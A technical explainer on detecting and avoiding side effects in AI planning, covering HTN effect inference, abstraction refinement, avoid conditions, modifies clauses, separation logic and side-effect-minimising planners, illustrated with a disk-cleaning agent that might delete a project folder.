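|---|---|---|---|
| project-exists | deleted | unchanged | possible deletion |
| cache-exists | unchanged | deleted | possible deletion |
| logs-exist | unchanged | deleted | possible deletion |
| disk-ok | added | added | guaranteed addition |

The planner can now detect that free-space might delete the project folder before the agent has chosen a method. If the next step is build-project, the planner cannot assume that the folder will still be there.

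This table covers all starting states, but an agent that knows its starting state can compute more precise lists. On a server that has a project folder but no logs, the second method cannot run, so free-space is certain to delete the folder. On a server with no project folder, free-space is certain to delete the cache and the logs.

Lists for a given state can also help check whether an abstraction is sound in the sense of Banihashemi and colleagues. The abstraction is unsound if a high-level fluent may be deleted but is not guaranteed to be.

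In the truck example, the definitions don't guarantee that the truck is no longer at A or B after get-to(C), although we would expect them to. This is because they allow any set of fluents as a starting state, including one in which the truck is at both A and B. Driving from A to C then leaves the truck "at B". Olz and colleagues note that one could exclude such states by using information about which fluents cannot be true together.

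### How a program finds the effects

Deciding whether free-space can delete the project folder is itself a planning problem, because a program has to determine whether the agent can execute any refinement that deletes it. Let f be the fluent that is true when the folder exists. The program adds a fluent, not-f, that is true exactly when f is false. It then runs a planner from a state in which every original fluent is true, looking for a way to carry out free-space that ends with not-f true. One starting state is enough because preconditions in this formalism can only require fluents to be true, so a refinement that the agent can execute in any state is also executable in this one. If the planner finds a solution, the deletion is possible. To establish that an effect is guaranteed, the program must also show that no refinement ends without it, which means proving that a planning problem has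 no solution.

Olz and colleagues prove that finding either kind of effect is as hard as HTN planning. The problem is PSPACE-complete if the methods are not recursive or are recursive only through their last task. Solving it then takes only a moderate amount of memory, but every known algorithm can take exponential time. With unrestricted recursion the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm must take exponential time in the worst case.

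They therefore propose a relaxation, which is to ignore the preconditions of all primitive tasks and treat every refinement as executable. For a fluent f, the procedure is then:

1. Remove from every method the primitive tasks that neither add nor delete f.
2. Mark every compound task that can now be refined into an empty sequence. These are the tasks with an empty method, then the tasks with a method made up only of marked tasks, and so on until there are no more to mark.
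3. Read each method from right to left. Keep the tasks up to and including the first one that is primitive or unmarked, and discard everything before it. The last task that affects f determines its final value, so earlier ones do not matter.
4. Find all the methods that the planner can still reach from c. If any of them contains a task that deletes f, the deletion is possible. If any contains a task that adds f, the addition is possible.
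5. The deletion is guaranteed if it is possible, the addition is not possible, and c is unmarked. The same rule applies to additions, with the roles reversed.

For project-exists, the first step leaves delete-project in one method of free-space and empties the other, so free-space is marked and the deletion is possible but not guaranteed. For disk-ok, both methods still contain a task that adds it, neither contains one that deletes it, and free-space is unmarked, so the addition is guaranteed.

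The procedure takes polynomial time even for tasks like get-to(C), because it examines the finite set of methods rather than the refinements.

The procedure ignores temporary changes because only the final value counts. A third method for free-space might copy the project folder to another server, delete the original, compress the copy and put it back. The last task that affects project-exists adds it, so this method contributes no deletion to the list, although a colleague who needed the folder in the meantime would find it missing.

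Ignoring preconditions can only add refinements, so the list of possible effects is an over-approximation: it contains every real possibility and perhaps some that cannot happen. Suppose another method disconnects an archive drive and then deletes an old archive from it. This method can never run because the deletion requires the drive to be connected, but the relaxed procedure still lists the deletion as a possible effect of free-space. The list of guaranteed effects may instead omit a real guarantee because of an unworkable method, but everything on it will hold after the task if the task can run at all. Both errors make side-effect checks more cautious.

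### How well the relaxation works on benchmarks

In *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks*, Olz, Lodemann and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on 26 domains from the planning competitions. To find the exact effects, they gave each question to up to three planners, allowing 30 minutes per planner and 15 days per problem. This was feasible only for the first problem in each domain, with one exception, and in 10 of the 26 domains they still could not get complete results for the compound tasks.

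One main cause was questions whose planning problem had no solution. Most planners are designed to find plans and may run forever without proving that none exists. This is a serious drawback for safety checks, because "this step cannot delete the folder" is a claim that a planning problem has no solution.

The relaxed procedure finished within 30 minutes on 887 of the 953 problems in the full benchmark set. It averaged 0.14 seconds per problem in the Robot domain and about four minutes in Freecell. It also narrows down the candidates for the exact calculation. In 15 domains where the comparison was possible, this cut the average time to compute the exact effects of compound tasks from 604 seconds to 286.

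For the 16 domains with complete results, the relaxed lists for compound tasks compare with the exact ones as follows:

| | Exact | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Possible deletions | 4,040 | 4,083 |
| Possible additions | 2,182 | 2,784 |
| Guaranteed deletions | all | 100% found |
| Guaranteed additions | all | 64% found |

About 1% of the possible deletions were false alarms, compared with 22% of the possible additions. The relaxation missed more than a third of the guaranteed additions.

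These results are encouraging for losses like that of the project folder. But whether a harm counts as a deletion or an addition depends on how the designer chose the fluents. For example, a spill can delete floor-dry or add floor-wet. The accuracy figures also come only from problems easy enough to solve exactly, so the relaxation may do worse on harder ones.

The lists also show that in some domains, a planner can predict very little of what a compound task will delete before refining it. In the Childsnack domain, a compound task had about 12 possible deletions on average, of which fewer than one was guaranteed. In the Entertainment domain, the average was also about 12, and none were guaranteed.

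It takes less computation to list every effect of every primitive task that appears anywhere below the compound task. Olz and colleagues found that in some domains, including Childsnack and Entertainment, fewer than half of the additions or deletions on such a list were possible effects. The relaxed procedure therefore avoids many false alarms that the list would produce.

### Effects that are possible only separately

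Every refinement of free-space deletes either the project folder alone or both the cache and the logs. These are the only two possible outcomes, but treating every subset of the three deletions as possible would give 2³ = 8.

This matters when losing one item is acceptable but losing both is not. If a task can delete either of two backups but never both, the list of possible effects includes both deletions, which wrongly suggests that the task could leave the owner with no backup.

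Olz and Bercher (2023), in *Can They Come Together?*, address this by checking whether a single refinement can produce all k effects in a set. Their program keeps a record for each distinct outcome of a task, with −1 for a fluent that the task deletes, 1 for one it adds and 0 for one it leaves alone. For the pair (project-exists, cache-exists), the methods of free-space give (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so no refinement of free-space deletes both. The second method does delete both cache-exists and logs-exist, since it gives (−1, −1) for that pair.

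Even under the relaxation, the problem is NP-complete when the set of fluents can be any size, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. Olz and Bercher prove this by encoding Boolean satisfiability problems as planning domains. Refining each compound task sets one variable to true or false, and each fluent represents a clause that at least one of these assignments must satisfy. A refinement that adds all the fluents therefore gives an assignment that satisfies every clause.

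Their program runs in polynomial time for a fixed k, but its worst-case running time contains the factor 3³ᵏ, which is 729 for pairs and about 2 × 10¹⁴ for sets of ten. The method is therefore practical for small sets that someone has already identified as important.

It could also detect losses that add up over several steps. In the earlier example, a plan deletes three backups in three steps. We could define a compound task whose only method is those three steps in order, and check whether the task can delete all three backups. Here k is 3 and the factor is 19,683. Someone still has to think of checking the backups as a set.

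All of these lists are computed as if the agent finishes one compound task before it starts the next. In many HTN problems, though, the planner can interleave the subtasks of different tasks. Olz and Bercher (2022), in *On the Efficient Inference of Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks*, extend the relaxed procedure to tasks whose subtasks are only partly ordered, but warn that the results hold only if no other task runs in between. For example, if free-space has only its second method, the cache is guaranteed to be gone when it ends. But if a build job recreates the cache between delete-cache and delete-logs, the cache will exist when free-space ends.

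### Some refinement or every refinement

In 2007, Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe instead described a high-level action by its reachable set, R_s(c) in the notation above, which is the set of all states that the agent can reach from a given state by some refinement of the action. For a plan of several high-level actions, the program finds every state that the first action can reach, then every state that the second can reach from each of those, and so on. If the final set contains a goal state, some refinement of the plan reaches the goal.

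They called this "angelic" semantics because the agent will eventually choose the refinement itself and can choose one that works. In ordinary planning under uncertainty, the environment determines the outcome, so a plan that must succeed has to work for every possible outcome.

Exact reachable sets take a lot of computation, so the planner uses two approximations. A lower set R⁻ contains only states that the agent can reach, though perhaps not all of them. An upper set R⁺ contains all the states it can reach and perhaps some that it can't. If R⁻ contains a goal state, the planner can commit to the high-level plan and work out the details later. If R⁺ contains no goal state, it can discard the plan. Otherwise it has to refine the plan further. According to Olz and colleagues, Marthi and colleagues gave no procedure for computing or checking these sets, and the inferred effects might help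 to provide one. For free-space, the two lists of effects give an R⁺ of eight states.

Side effects need a different test from goals:

| Claim | What establishes it |
|---|---|
| Some refinement reaches the goal | R⁻ contains a goal state |
| No refinement reaches the goal | R⁺ contains no goal state |
| No refinement ends in a harmful state | R⁺ contains no harmful state |
| Some refinement reaches the goal and ends without harm | R⁻ contains a goal state that is not harmful |

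Free-space passes the tests in the first and last rows, since deleting the cache and logs reaches the goal and keeps the project folder. It fails the test in the third row because R⁺ contains states in which the folder has been deleted. A planner that checks only whether some refinement works will accept free-space, and an agent that prefers short refinements will then delete the folder.

Later work added costs to the reachable sets. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) gives each abstract action lower and upper bounds on its cost, because finding the exact cost may be as hard as the original planning problem. With these bounds, their planner found near-optimal paths for a robot among doors and switches in problems with 10¹³ states.

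A planner could try to handle side effects this way by including damage in the cost, but both bounds are about the cheapest refinement. An upper bound of £10 means that from every starting state it covers, some refinement costs at most £10, while another refinement of the same action could cost £1,000. This causes no trouble in Vega-Brown and Roy's system, where the planner works out the whole path and the robot follows it. If the planner passed the abstract action to another program to carry out, it would need a bound on the most expensive refinement that program might choose.

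A high-level step is safe if every permitted refinement is harmless, or if something ensures that the agent uses a harmless one. The second condition is often easier to meet. According to Olz and colleagues, an HTN formalism that Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau published in 1996 lets the designer require a condition to hold immediately after a compound task. The planner must then choose a refinement that satisfies that condition. Requiring project-exists to hold immediately after free-space would rule out deleting the folder.

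The designer could also remove the harmful method. Free-space would then be guaranteed to delete the cache and logs, and it could no longer delete the project folder. But on a server without logs, free-space would have no executable refinement, so the agent would have to free the space another way or report that it cannot.

### Summary information for several agents

Bradley Clement, Edmund Durfee and Anthony Barrett had already computed similar lists to coordinate the plans of several agents without working out every detail. In their 2007 paper, they call the result summary information. For each abstract task, it records which conditions must hold and which may hold, along with timing information. Their formalism also covers limited resources, which true-or-false fluents represent poorly.

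Suppose one agent is going to carry out free-space while another carries out build-project. Their summaries show that free-space may delete the project folder and that build-project must have it. The coordinator can put build-project first or restrict free-space to its second method, without planning either task in detail. If every refinement of free-space deleted the folder, the coordinator could prevent the conflict only by putting build-project first.

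Clement and colleagues keep the computation fast by building each task's summary from its immediate subplans rather than the whole hierarchy below it. Olz and colleagues point out that this loses information about how preconditions and effects interact at deeper levels. Clement's method also requires a hierarchy without recursion, so it could not handle get-to(C). The relaxed procedure handles recursion and finds every effect of the relaxed problem, but it ignores preconditions.

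### False alarms and effects that stay hidden

Over-approximation keeps the program from missing any possible effect in the detailed model, but it also produces false alarms. An agent that refused every step with a possible harmful effect would refuse free-space, even though one of its methods is harmless. It would also refuse steps because of refinements that can never run or combinations of effects that can never occur.

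The problem tends to be worse for more abstract tasks, which have more tasks below them. In the Assembly domain, the average number of possible deletions per compound task stayed between three and seven in the three problems that Olz and colleagues report in detail, but the largest number for any one task rose from 13 in the first problem to 361 in the last. A person asked to approve that task would probably not read all 361. The lists are more useful if someone marks in advance which fluents matter. The program can then report only those, and the agent can refine only the steps that could affect them.

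The lists also depend on the methods and primitive tasks the designer wrote down. If the program that carries out free-space can also delete old email, but no method includes this, the loss of the email will not be listed as a possible effect. The corresponding requirement is explicit in Vega-Brown and Roy's planner, where every detailed plan that an abstract action covers must belong to one of its refinements.

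The inference also cannot find an effect that is missing from a primitive task's description. Suppose the designer has removed the method that deletes the project folder, but clearing the cache follows a link to that folder, as in the earlier example. The description of delete-cache mentions only cache-exists. Both the exact and the relaxed procedures will then report that free-space cannot delete the project folder, even though the agent will delete it when it clears the cache.

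## Can a more detailed check prove that nothing else was touched?

The inferred lists describe one high-level action at a time. Engineers who verify chips and software often need to show something stronger, that a system never does a certain thing, whatever order events come in. They can try to prove this with a model checker, which searches a model of the system for any sequence of steps that ends in a forbidden state. They can also declare which parts of the state a program may read or change and check that it stays within them. This rules out every other change without a search.

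### Searching for a path to a bad state

Suppose again that the disk agent can delete the project folder only by clearing a cache that contains a link to it. This time the model includes the link, so it has four fluents (project-exists, cache-exists, logs-exist and link-in-cache) and two actions:

- clear-cache requires the cache to exist. It removes the cache and any link in it. If there was a link, it also deletes the project folder.
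- delete-logs requires the logs to exist, and removes them.

At the start, the project, cache and logs exist, and there is no link. We want to know whether any sequence of actions can delete the project folder.

A program could simply try all 16 states. With 300 fluents there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is why model checkers merge states. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, use a method called existential abstraction. A function h assigns each detailed state to an abstract state. There is a transition from abstract state A to abstract state B if at least one detailed state in A has a transition to at least one detailed state in B:

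R̂(A, B) if and only if ∃s ∃t. h(s) = A ∧ h(t) = B ∧ R(s, t)

The abstract model is an over-approximation. Each step of a real path s₀, s₁, …, s_k gives an abstract transition, so h(s₀), h(s₁), …, h(s_k) is a path in the abstract model. If s_k is a bad state, the abstract path ends in an abstract state that contains a bad state. So if no abstract path leads to such a state, no real path of any length leads to a bad state.

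This only helps if the abstraction keeps bad states separate from good ones. Clarke and colleagues call an abstraction appropriate for a specification if it merges states only when the same basic statements from the specification are true in them. An abstraction that recorded only disk-ok would merge states with the project folder and states without it, so a check using it could never rule out the loss of the folder. Their program avoids this by building its first abstraction from the statements in the specification and the conditions in the system's own code.

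A sound abstraction for planning gives a guarantee in the opposite direction. As Cui and colleagues note, any refinement of an abstract solution solves the original problem. With an existential abstraction, an abstract path may have no real counterpart. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If we merge green and yellow into "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to "go", so the abstract light can stay at "go" forever, although the real light always turns red again. Clarke and colleagues call such a false alarm a spurious counterexample.

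### Splitting states only where a false alarm requires it

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement uses each false alarm to decide which detail to add:

1. Build a coarse abstraction that is appropriate for the specification.
2. Search for an abstract path to a bad state. If there is none, the specification holds.
3. Replay the path in the detailed model. If it works there too, report it as a real violation.
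4. Otherwise, find the abstract state where the replay first fails, split it so that the same path cannot occur again, and return to step 2.

For the server, the program can begin with two abstract states, "folder exists" and "folder gone". An abstract transition leads from the first to the second through clear-cache, because some states in "folder exists" have a link in the cache. The program replays this path from the real starting state. Clearing the cache there removes only the cache, so the folder still exists, although the abstract path ends in "folder gone".

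The program therefore splits "folder exists" into states with a link and states without one. The real start has no link, and neither action creates one, so every transition from the start's abstract state leads back to it, and "folder gone" can no longer be reached. This proves that no sequence of these actions deletes the project folder. The proof uses three abstract states and doesn't distinguish whether the logs exist.

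If we add an action build-project that puts a link to the project folder in the cache, the search finds a new abstract path in which the agent builds the project and then clears the cache. The replay succeeds, and the program reports the sequence. Neither action would delete the folder if the agent took it alone in the initial state.

An abstract state can usually be split in many ways. The split has to put the detailed states that the replay can reach but cannot continue from on one side, and those that have the next transition but that the replay cannot reach on the other. In the server example, the first group is the states without a link and the second is the states with one. All other states can go on either side. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split that gives the smallest abstract model is NP-hard, so they use a faster method that gives a reasonably small one. Finding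 the exact abstract transitions usually takes too much computation as well, so they use an approximation that may include extra transitions. The extra transitions can cause more false alarms but cannot hide a violation.

Two existing model checkers could not handle a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements) and 10,000 lines of code. A program that used the new method left out the details of 144 variables and found a subtle error after three rounds of abstraction refinement. For specifications whose violations are either finite paths or paths that end in a loop, the method always finishes with a proof or a real violation.

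### Why a planner does not treat a side effect as a flaw

Seipp and Helmert (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement for Classical Planning*, apply the same loop to plans. Their program looks for a path to the goal instead of a path to a bad state. It finds the cheapest abstract plan, replays it in detail and splits an abstract state if it finds one of three flaws:

- The preconditions of the next action do not hold.
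- The action leads to a detailed state outside the abstract state that the plan predicted.
- The plan ends in a state that does not satisfy the goal.

If the replay finds none of these, the program returns the plan. More often, the program stops early and uses the abstraction to estimate each state's distance from the goal, which helps another planner search faster. There are usually many optimal abstract plans to replay, and *New Refinement Strategies for Cartesian Abstractions* (Speck and Seipp, 2022) shows that the choice among them critically affects the method.

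In Seipp and Helmert's example, a robot must move a ball from room A to room B. The robot can be in either room, and the ball can be in either room or in the robot's gripper, which makes six detailed states. The program starts with a single abstract state and estimates that the task will take 0 actions. As it splits states, the estimate rises to 1, then 2, then 3. At that point the abstract plan is to grab the ball, move to room B and drop it, and the program stops because this plan has no flaw.

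By then the program has five abstract states. It has separated all the detailed states except the two in which the ball is in room B, one with the robot in room A and one with it in room B. The robot's final location does not affect the goal, so no failed replay caused the program to split these two states. If someone in room A needs the robot next, the abstraction cannot show that the robot will have left.

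The disk agent has the same problem if it can delete the project folder directly. The folder exists, so the action is possible, and the replay follows the abstract path until disk use falls below 90%. The program finds no flaw and returns the plan, although its detailed model includes the loss of the folder. It will treat that loss as a flaw only if someone has stated that the folder must survive.

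### Planning with avoid conditions

In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) let a designer specify an avoid condition φ, a formula that must be false in the starting state and after every action of the plan. For the server, φ could be ¬project-exists.

Because φ applies to every state along the way, it also rules out temporary losses, which the inferred lists from HTN planning did not cover. It covers losses that add up, too. If φ is the condition that no backup exists, a planner can delete two of three backups but not the third.

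In one version of their program, Steinmetz and colleagues add a fourth flaw to Seipp and Helmert's three, which is that a state in the replay satisfies φ. The program then splits the abstract state to isolate the forbidden part. This can take several splits, because in this type of abstraction each variable has its own set of allowed values, independent of the others. Suppose an abstract state covers all eight combinations of three backups being present or missing. To isolate the combination in which all are missing, the program needs four pieces:

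- the first backup exists
- the first is missing and the second exists
- the first two are missing and the third exists
- all three are missing

A planner can avoid the forbidden condition φ by discarding every state that satisfies it, but it may then waste time exploring states from which it can't reach the goal without φ. Suppose the server has no logs and clearing the cache does not free enough space, so every plan that reaches the goal deletes the project folder. If the server also has 20 tiny files that the agent may delete, the planner may have to try all 2²¹ (about two million) combinations of clearing the cache and deleting files before it can conclude that no permitted plan exists.

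Steinmetz and colleagues tested two ways to predict this. The first uses abstraction. The program can discard a state if every abstract path from it to the goal passes through an abstract state whose concrete states all satisfy φ. The second uses traps. A trap is a set of states that the agent can leave only by a transition that starts or ends in a state satisfying φ. Any goal state in the trap must also satisfy φ.

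They created test problems by separating the avoid conditions from the action descriptions in six existing planning domains and, in four transport domains, by adding rules that forbade certain combinations of roads. Each attempt had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The table gives the abstraction methods' results with a limit of 25,000 abstract states.

| Method | Plans found, out of 573 | Proofs that no permitted plan exists, out of 290 |
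|---|---|---|
| Add "not φ" to every action's preconditions | 43 | 37 |
| Discard states that satisfy φ | 271 | 83 |
| Also predict by abstraction, ignoring φ when splitting | 267 | 83 |
| Also predict by abstraction, with φ as a fourth flaw | 262 | 86 |
| Also predict by abstraction, splitting on φ first | 162 | 100 |
| Also predict by traps (two methods combined) | 279 | 139 |

Discarding forbidden states works almost as well for finding plans as the best method. In three of the domains, φ was unavoidable only from states that already satisfied it, so prediction only added work. Adding the condition to every action did badly mainly because the planner's standard conversion of the resulting formulas can make them exponentially longer.

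Prediction helps much more when no permitted plan exists. An agent that can prove this can tell its user that the task conflicts with the condition, instead of searching until it runs out of time. Even with traps, though, the program failed to find such a proof for more than half of the unsolvable problems.

Avoid conditions turn a disregarded effect into a constraint, but someone has to write them. If a designer protects the project folder but forgets a colleague's dataset, the dataset remains unprotected. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that an automatic analysis of the domain could supply some conditions, but that analysis would also need information about which states are dangerous.

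### Declaring what a program may change

Programmers have their own version of the frame problem, which is the subject of Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*. (Reiter is the author of the successor state axioms.) A specification traditionally states what must be true before a procedure runs and what must be true afterwards. For the disk, it could be:

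- Before: disk use is at least 90%.
- After: disk use is below 90%.

A procedure that deletes the project folder satisfies this, and so does one that erases the whole disk. The designer could add that the project folder still exists afterwards, and the dataset, and the photographs, but this is the long list of non-changes that McCarthy and Hayes wanted to avoid. Many specification languages instead have a "modifies" clause:

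- Modifies: cache, logs.

If M is the set of things in the clause, everything else that existed before must keep its value:

∀x ∉ M. value of x afterwards = value of x before

STRIPS makes the same assumption about every fluent outside an action's add and delete lists, but a verifier can check a modifies clause against the program's code. The verifier for the programming language Dafny, for instance, checks that every existing object the code writes to is in the clause. If one procedure calls another, the caller's clause must also include everything the called procedure may modify. The verifier considers all branches of the program, including those that rarely run. The work grows with the length of the code but doesn't depend on how many things are outside the clause, such as other folders on the server.

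### The frame rule of separation logic

A modifies clause is harder to check when two names can refer to the same thing. If the cache contains a link to the project folder, a procedure can delete the folder without using the folder's own name. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, deals with this problem for computer memory.

Separation logic's main addition to ordinary logic is a connective written ∗. The formula P ∗ R means that the memory consists of two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other satisfying R. The formula x ↦ 5 describes a memory with a single cell, at address x, that contains 5. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if program C starts in a state satisfying P, it runs without error, and if it finishes, the final state satisfies Q. Using any existing cell outside the part that P describes counts as an error,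 so P has to cover the program's whole footprint.

The frame rule is:

If {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, provided that C assigns to no variable that occurs in R.

Take a program with one instruction, [x] := 0, which puts 0 in the cell at address x. We can prove

{x ↦ 5} [x] := 0 {x ↦ 0}

and the frame rule then gives

{x ↦ 5 ∗ y ↦ 5} [x] := 0 {x ↦ 0 ∗ y ↦ 5}

The cell at y still contains 5. This conclusion could be false if an ordinary "and" replaced ∗. If x and y were the same address, "the cell at x contains 5 and the cell at y contains 5" would be true at the start, and the instruction would change the cell at y too. ∗ excludes that case because one cell cannot be in both parts.

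The side condition is about variables, which can change even when no cell does. Suppose x is address 100, the cell there contains 5, and R is x ↦ 5. The instruction x := 200 changes no cell, but afterwards R is about the cell at address 200, which may contain anything. The rule therefore does not let us conclude that R still holds after an instruction that assigns to x.

### Why a footprint reverses the burden

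The frame rule holds for any R that meets the side condition. One proof that a program needs only the cache and the logs therefore also shows that it will not change the project folder, the colleague's dataset or files that nobody has thought about. The designer does not have to list them or decide which ones matter.

This also catches the link if the verifier works from the code rather than a planner's description of it. A routine that clears the cache and follows links cannot have a proof that mentions only the cache, because on some runs it also uses the project folder. The designer must either include the folder in the footprint, where a reviewer can see it, or change the routine to remove the link without following it.

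Mistakes in the two kinds of list have opposite results:

| | Avoid condition | Declared footprint |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer lists | What must not happen | What the program may read or change |
| If the list is too short | The check can pass a harmful plan | The check rejects a program that needs more |
| If the list is too long | The check rejects harmless plans | The check can pass harm inside the footprint |

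A designer will probably notice a footprint that is too short, because a working program will fail the check. The designer may then be tempted to widen the footprint until the program passes. If the agent writes both the program and the footprint, it can declare the whole disk and pass every time, so the person who sets the task should write the footprint or at least review it. Reviewing a list of two folders is usually much easier than reviewing the program.

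A footprint also doesn't protect what is inside it. If an agent's task is to tidy a folder of backups, the folder has to be in the footprint, and the agent may then delete every backup. An avoid condition can prevent this by requiring that at least one backup always remains, while the footprint protects everything outside the folder.

### Where footprints fail

The proof is valid only if every operation the program uses has a correct footprint. This is realistic for a program written in one language with a verifier. It is much harder for an agent that runs shell commands, since a command such as "make" can run any program its makefile specifies. No general procedure can determine in advance which files an arbitrary program will change. The operating system can instead block every write outside the permitted folders while the program runs, and many permission policies for language-model agents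 work this way. Describing a tool as read-only declares a footprint without checking it.

Programs with separate footprints can still affect each other through a shared resource. Suppose a build job writes only to its own folder but fills the disk. A database on the same server can then no longer save new records. The designer could treat free disk space as part of the state and include it in the footprint of every program that writes to disk. But those footprints would then all overlap, and the designer could no longer use the frame rule to show that two such programs don't affect each other.

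The frame rule also preserves only facts that depend solely on the untouched part. If the project needs a downloaded library that exists only in the cache, clearing the cache leaves every file in the project folder unchanged, but the project no longer runs. The rule does not preserve the fact that the project runs, because that fact depends on both folders. This is logically correct, but a person who reads "modifies: cache, logs" may not realize that the project is at risk.

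A detailed check can also miss side effects that occur through other agents. Concurrent versions of separation logic can prove that programs running at the same time do not interfere with each other, provided each keeps to its own footprint, but they do not cover unverified programs or people. Suppose a colleague's script treats missing logs as a sign that the server has been retired, and deletes the server's backups. If our agent deletes only the logs, as its footprint allows, the script then deletes the backups. The proof that our agent did not write to the backups is still correct, but it does not show that the agent's actions cannot cause their loss.

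In the physical world, it is hard even to identify the separate parts. Computer memory has cells with distinct addresses, and a write to one normally doesn't change the others. (On some memory chips, however, a program can change bits in neighbouring rows by accessing one row many times in quick succession, a fault known as Rowhammer.) A robot that fetches a cup may have a declared footprint of "the cup", but a spoon in the cup moves too. To apply something like the frame rule to the spoon, the robot would first have to establish that the spoon is separate from the cup.

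A designer can get closer to the guarantee for memory by defining the footprint as a region of space. If a fence or a mechanical stop keeps the robot's arm within one metre of its base, the arm cannot directly touch a vase three metres away, so the designer doesn't have to list the vase. But the robot can still affect things outside that region by dropping a cup that rolls across the floor or knocking over a shelf longer than a metre.

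## How can a planner avoid side effects that its model represents?

Footprints and avoid conditions apply to one program or one task at a time. An agent that gets many tasks from the same owner needs a rule that its planner can apply to every plan. The owner can state once what the agent must leave alone, or the planner can look for plans that disturb as little as possible. Both approaches deal with disregarded effects, which the model predicts but the goal does not mention.

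### Constraints that outrank the goal

The disk-cleaning agent is based on a scenario in Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). In their version, the agent deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. To prevent this, they proposed two kinds of constraint. Under dont-disturb(C), the agent must never make the condition C false. Under restore(C), it may make C false for a while but should make it true again by the end.

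Let W₀ be the starting state, W_j the state after the j-th action, W_n the final state and G the goal. Cθ is the condition C applied to particular objects, such as one file, and ⊨ means "entails".

- dont-disturb(C): if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then W_j ⊨ Cθ for every j
- restore(C): if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then W_n ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Both constraints protect only what was true at the start. If the owner wants certain files to be private and one of them is already public, the agent does not have to make it private. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so no set of them can be contradictory.

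A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the goal, so the agent must refuse a task that it can complete only by violating the constraint. A restore constraint has lower priority than the goal, on the view that a direct order matters more than tidiness.

Suppose the owner specifies dont-disturb(backed-up(f) ∨ exists(f)), which means that every file f must have a backup or still exist. The planner is considering an action that deletes paper.tex, with the effect ¬exists(paper.tex). Before adding any action, it compares each effect with each constraint and works out when the effect would break the constraint. In this case, the effect breaks it if paper.tex has no backup. The planner must then make one of four repairs:

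- **Disavow:** It can add the action if the effect was already true at the start. This would apply if the agent had created paper.tex itself during the plan, but the file existed before.
- **Confront:** If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can make sure that the condition is false. Deleting a file has no such condition. Clearing a cache, however, deletes the project folder only if the cache contains a link to it, so the planner could have the agent remove the link first.
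- **Evade:** It can make sure that the constraint still holds after the action, here by having the agent back up paper.tex before deleting it.
- **Refuse:** It can reject the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Comparing an action's effects with one constraint takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of effects and c is the number of basic statements in the constraint. Checking an action with five effects against 100 constraints of two statements each takes about 1,000 comparisons. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to consider, but the planner may have to search much deeper to find a safe plan, or may search forever.

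For restore constraints, the planner first finds a plan that reaches the goal and then adds clean-up goals. For example, an agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them would compress them again afterwards. Because the planner does not revisit its first plan, it can leave side effects that no action can undo, even if another plan would have avoided them. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, which they attribute partly to most actions being reversible.

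Banning domain axioms, which are general laws such as "things in a container move with it", keeps the test for violations simple. The planner then cannot derive indirect effects, so the designer has to write each one into every action that could cause it. Suppose a spoon is in a cup in the cupboard, and the owner adds the constraint dont-disturb(spoon-in-cupboard). If the description of take(cup) includes the effect "if the spoon is in the cup, it leaves the cupboard", the planner detects the violation and can have the robot first move the spoon from the cup to the cupboard shelf. If the designer left out that effect, the planner misses the violation and accepts the action.

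### Counting changes and counting blocked goals

A dont-disturb constraint protects only what the owner has thought of. Klassen and colleagues instead search for plans with as few side effects as possible. They translate the original problem into one with action costs, which an ordinary cost-minimizing planner can solve. Their simplest measure counts fluent side effects, the changed fluents that the goal did not ask for. The translation works like this:

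1. The planner uses the ordinary actions until the goal holds.
2. It then adds a special action called "end", after which no ordinary action is possible.
3. For each fluent outside the goal, it must add one of two bookkeeping actions. One is free but requires the fluent to have its original value. The other costs 1 and requires the fluent to have changed.

The plan with the lowest penalty is therefore the one with the fewest fluent side effects. On the server, deleting the project folder changes one fluent outside the goal, while deleting the cache and the logs changes two, so a planner that minimizes changes will delete the project folder. The designer could give that folder's fluent a higher weight, but only after recognizing that the folder matters.

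Two other measures concern agents who act after the plan has finished. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have reached some goal from the starting state but cannot reach it from the final state. It has a policy side effect if a particular policy would have reached the goal from the starting state but does not reach it from the final state. If a colleague wants to build the project, deleting the folder causes a goal side effect because it makes the build impossible. Clearing the cache might cause only a policy side effect, if the colleague's build script expects a library in the cache but the colleague can download the library again.

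To count goal side effects, the planner needs a list of goals that other agents may have. After reaching its own goal, it saves the state and tries to plan for the first goal on the list, using the other agent's actions. If it finds no such plan, it adds that goal's weight to its penalty. It then goes back to the saved state and tries the next goal. For the colleague's goal, deleting the project folder adds a penalty of 1 and deleting the cache and logs adds 0, so the planner now keeps the folder. Each weight can be the probability that someone will want that goal.

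One of the test problems has a robot truck that must cross a grid to a factory, leaving oil on every cell it touches. A beaver and a raccoon cannot enter oily cells, and between them they have three goals that the oil could block. The truck can clean up to three cells. The table shows the results for this problem and two others:

| Problem | What the planner minimized | Fluent side effects | Goal side effects | Planning time |
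|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | Nothing | 17 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| | Fluent side effects | 13 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| | Goal side effects | not reported | 1 | 38.0 s |
| Floortile-a | Nothing | 6 | 0 | 0.5 s |
| | Fluent side effects | 2 | 1 | 16.9 s |
| | Goal side effects | not reported | 0 | 56.4 s |
| Storage-c | Nothing | 14 | 2 | 0.4 s |
| | Fluent side effects | 10 | 0 | 7.0 s |
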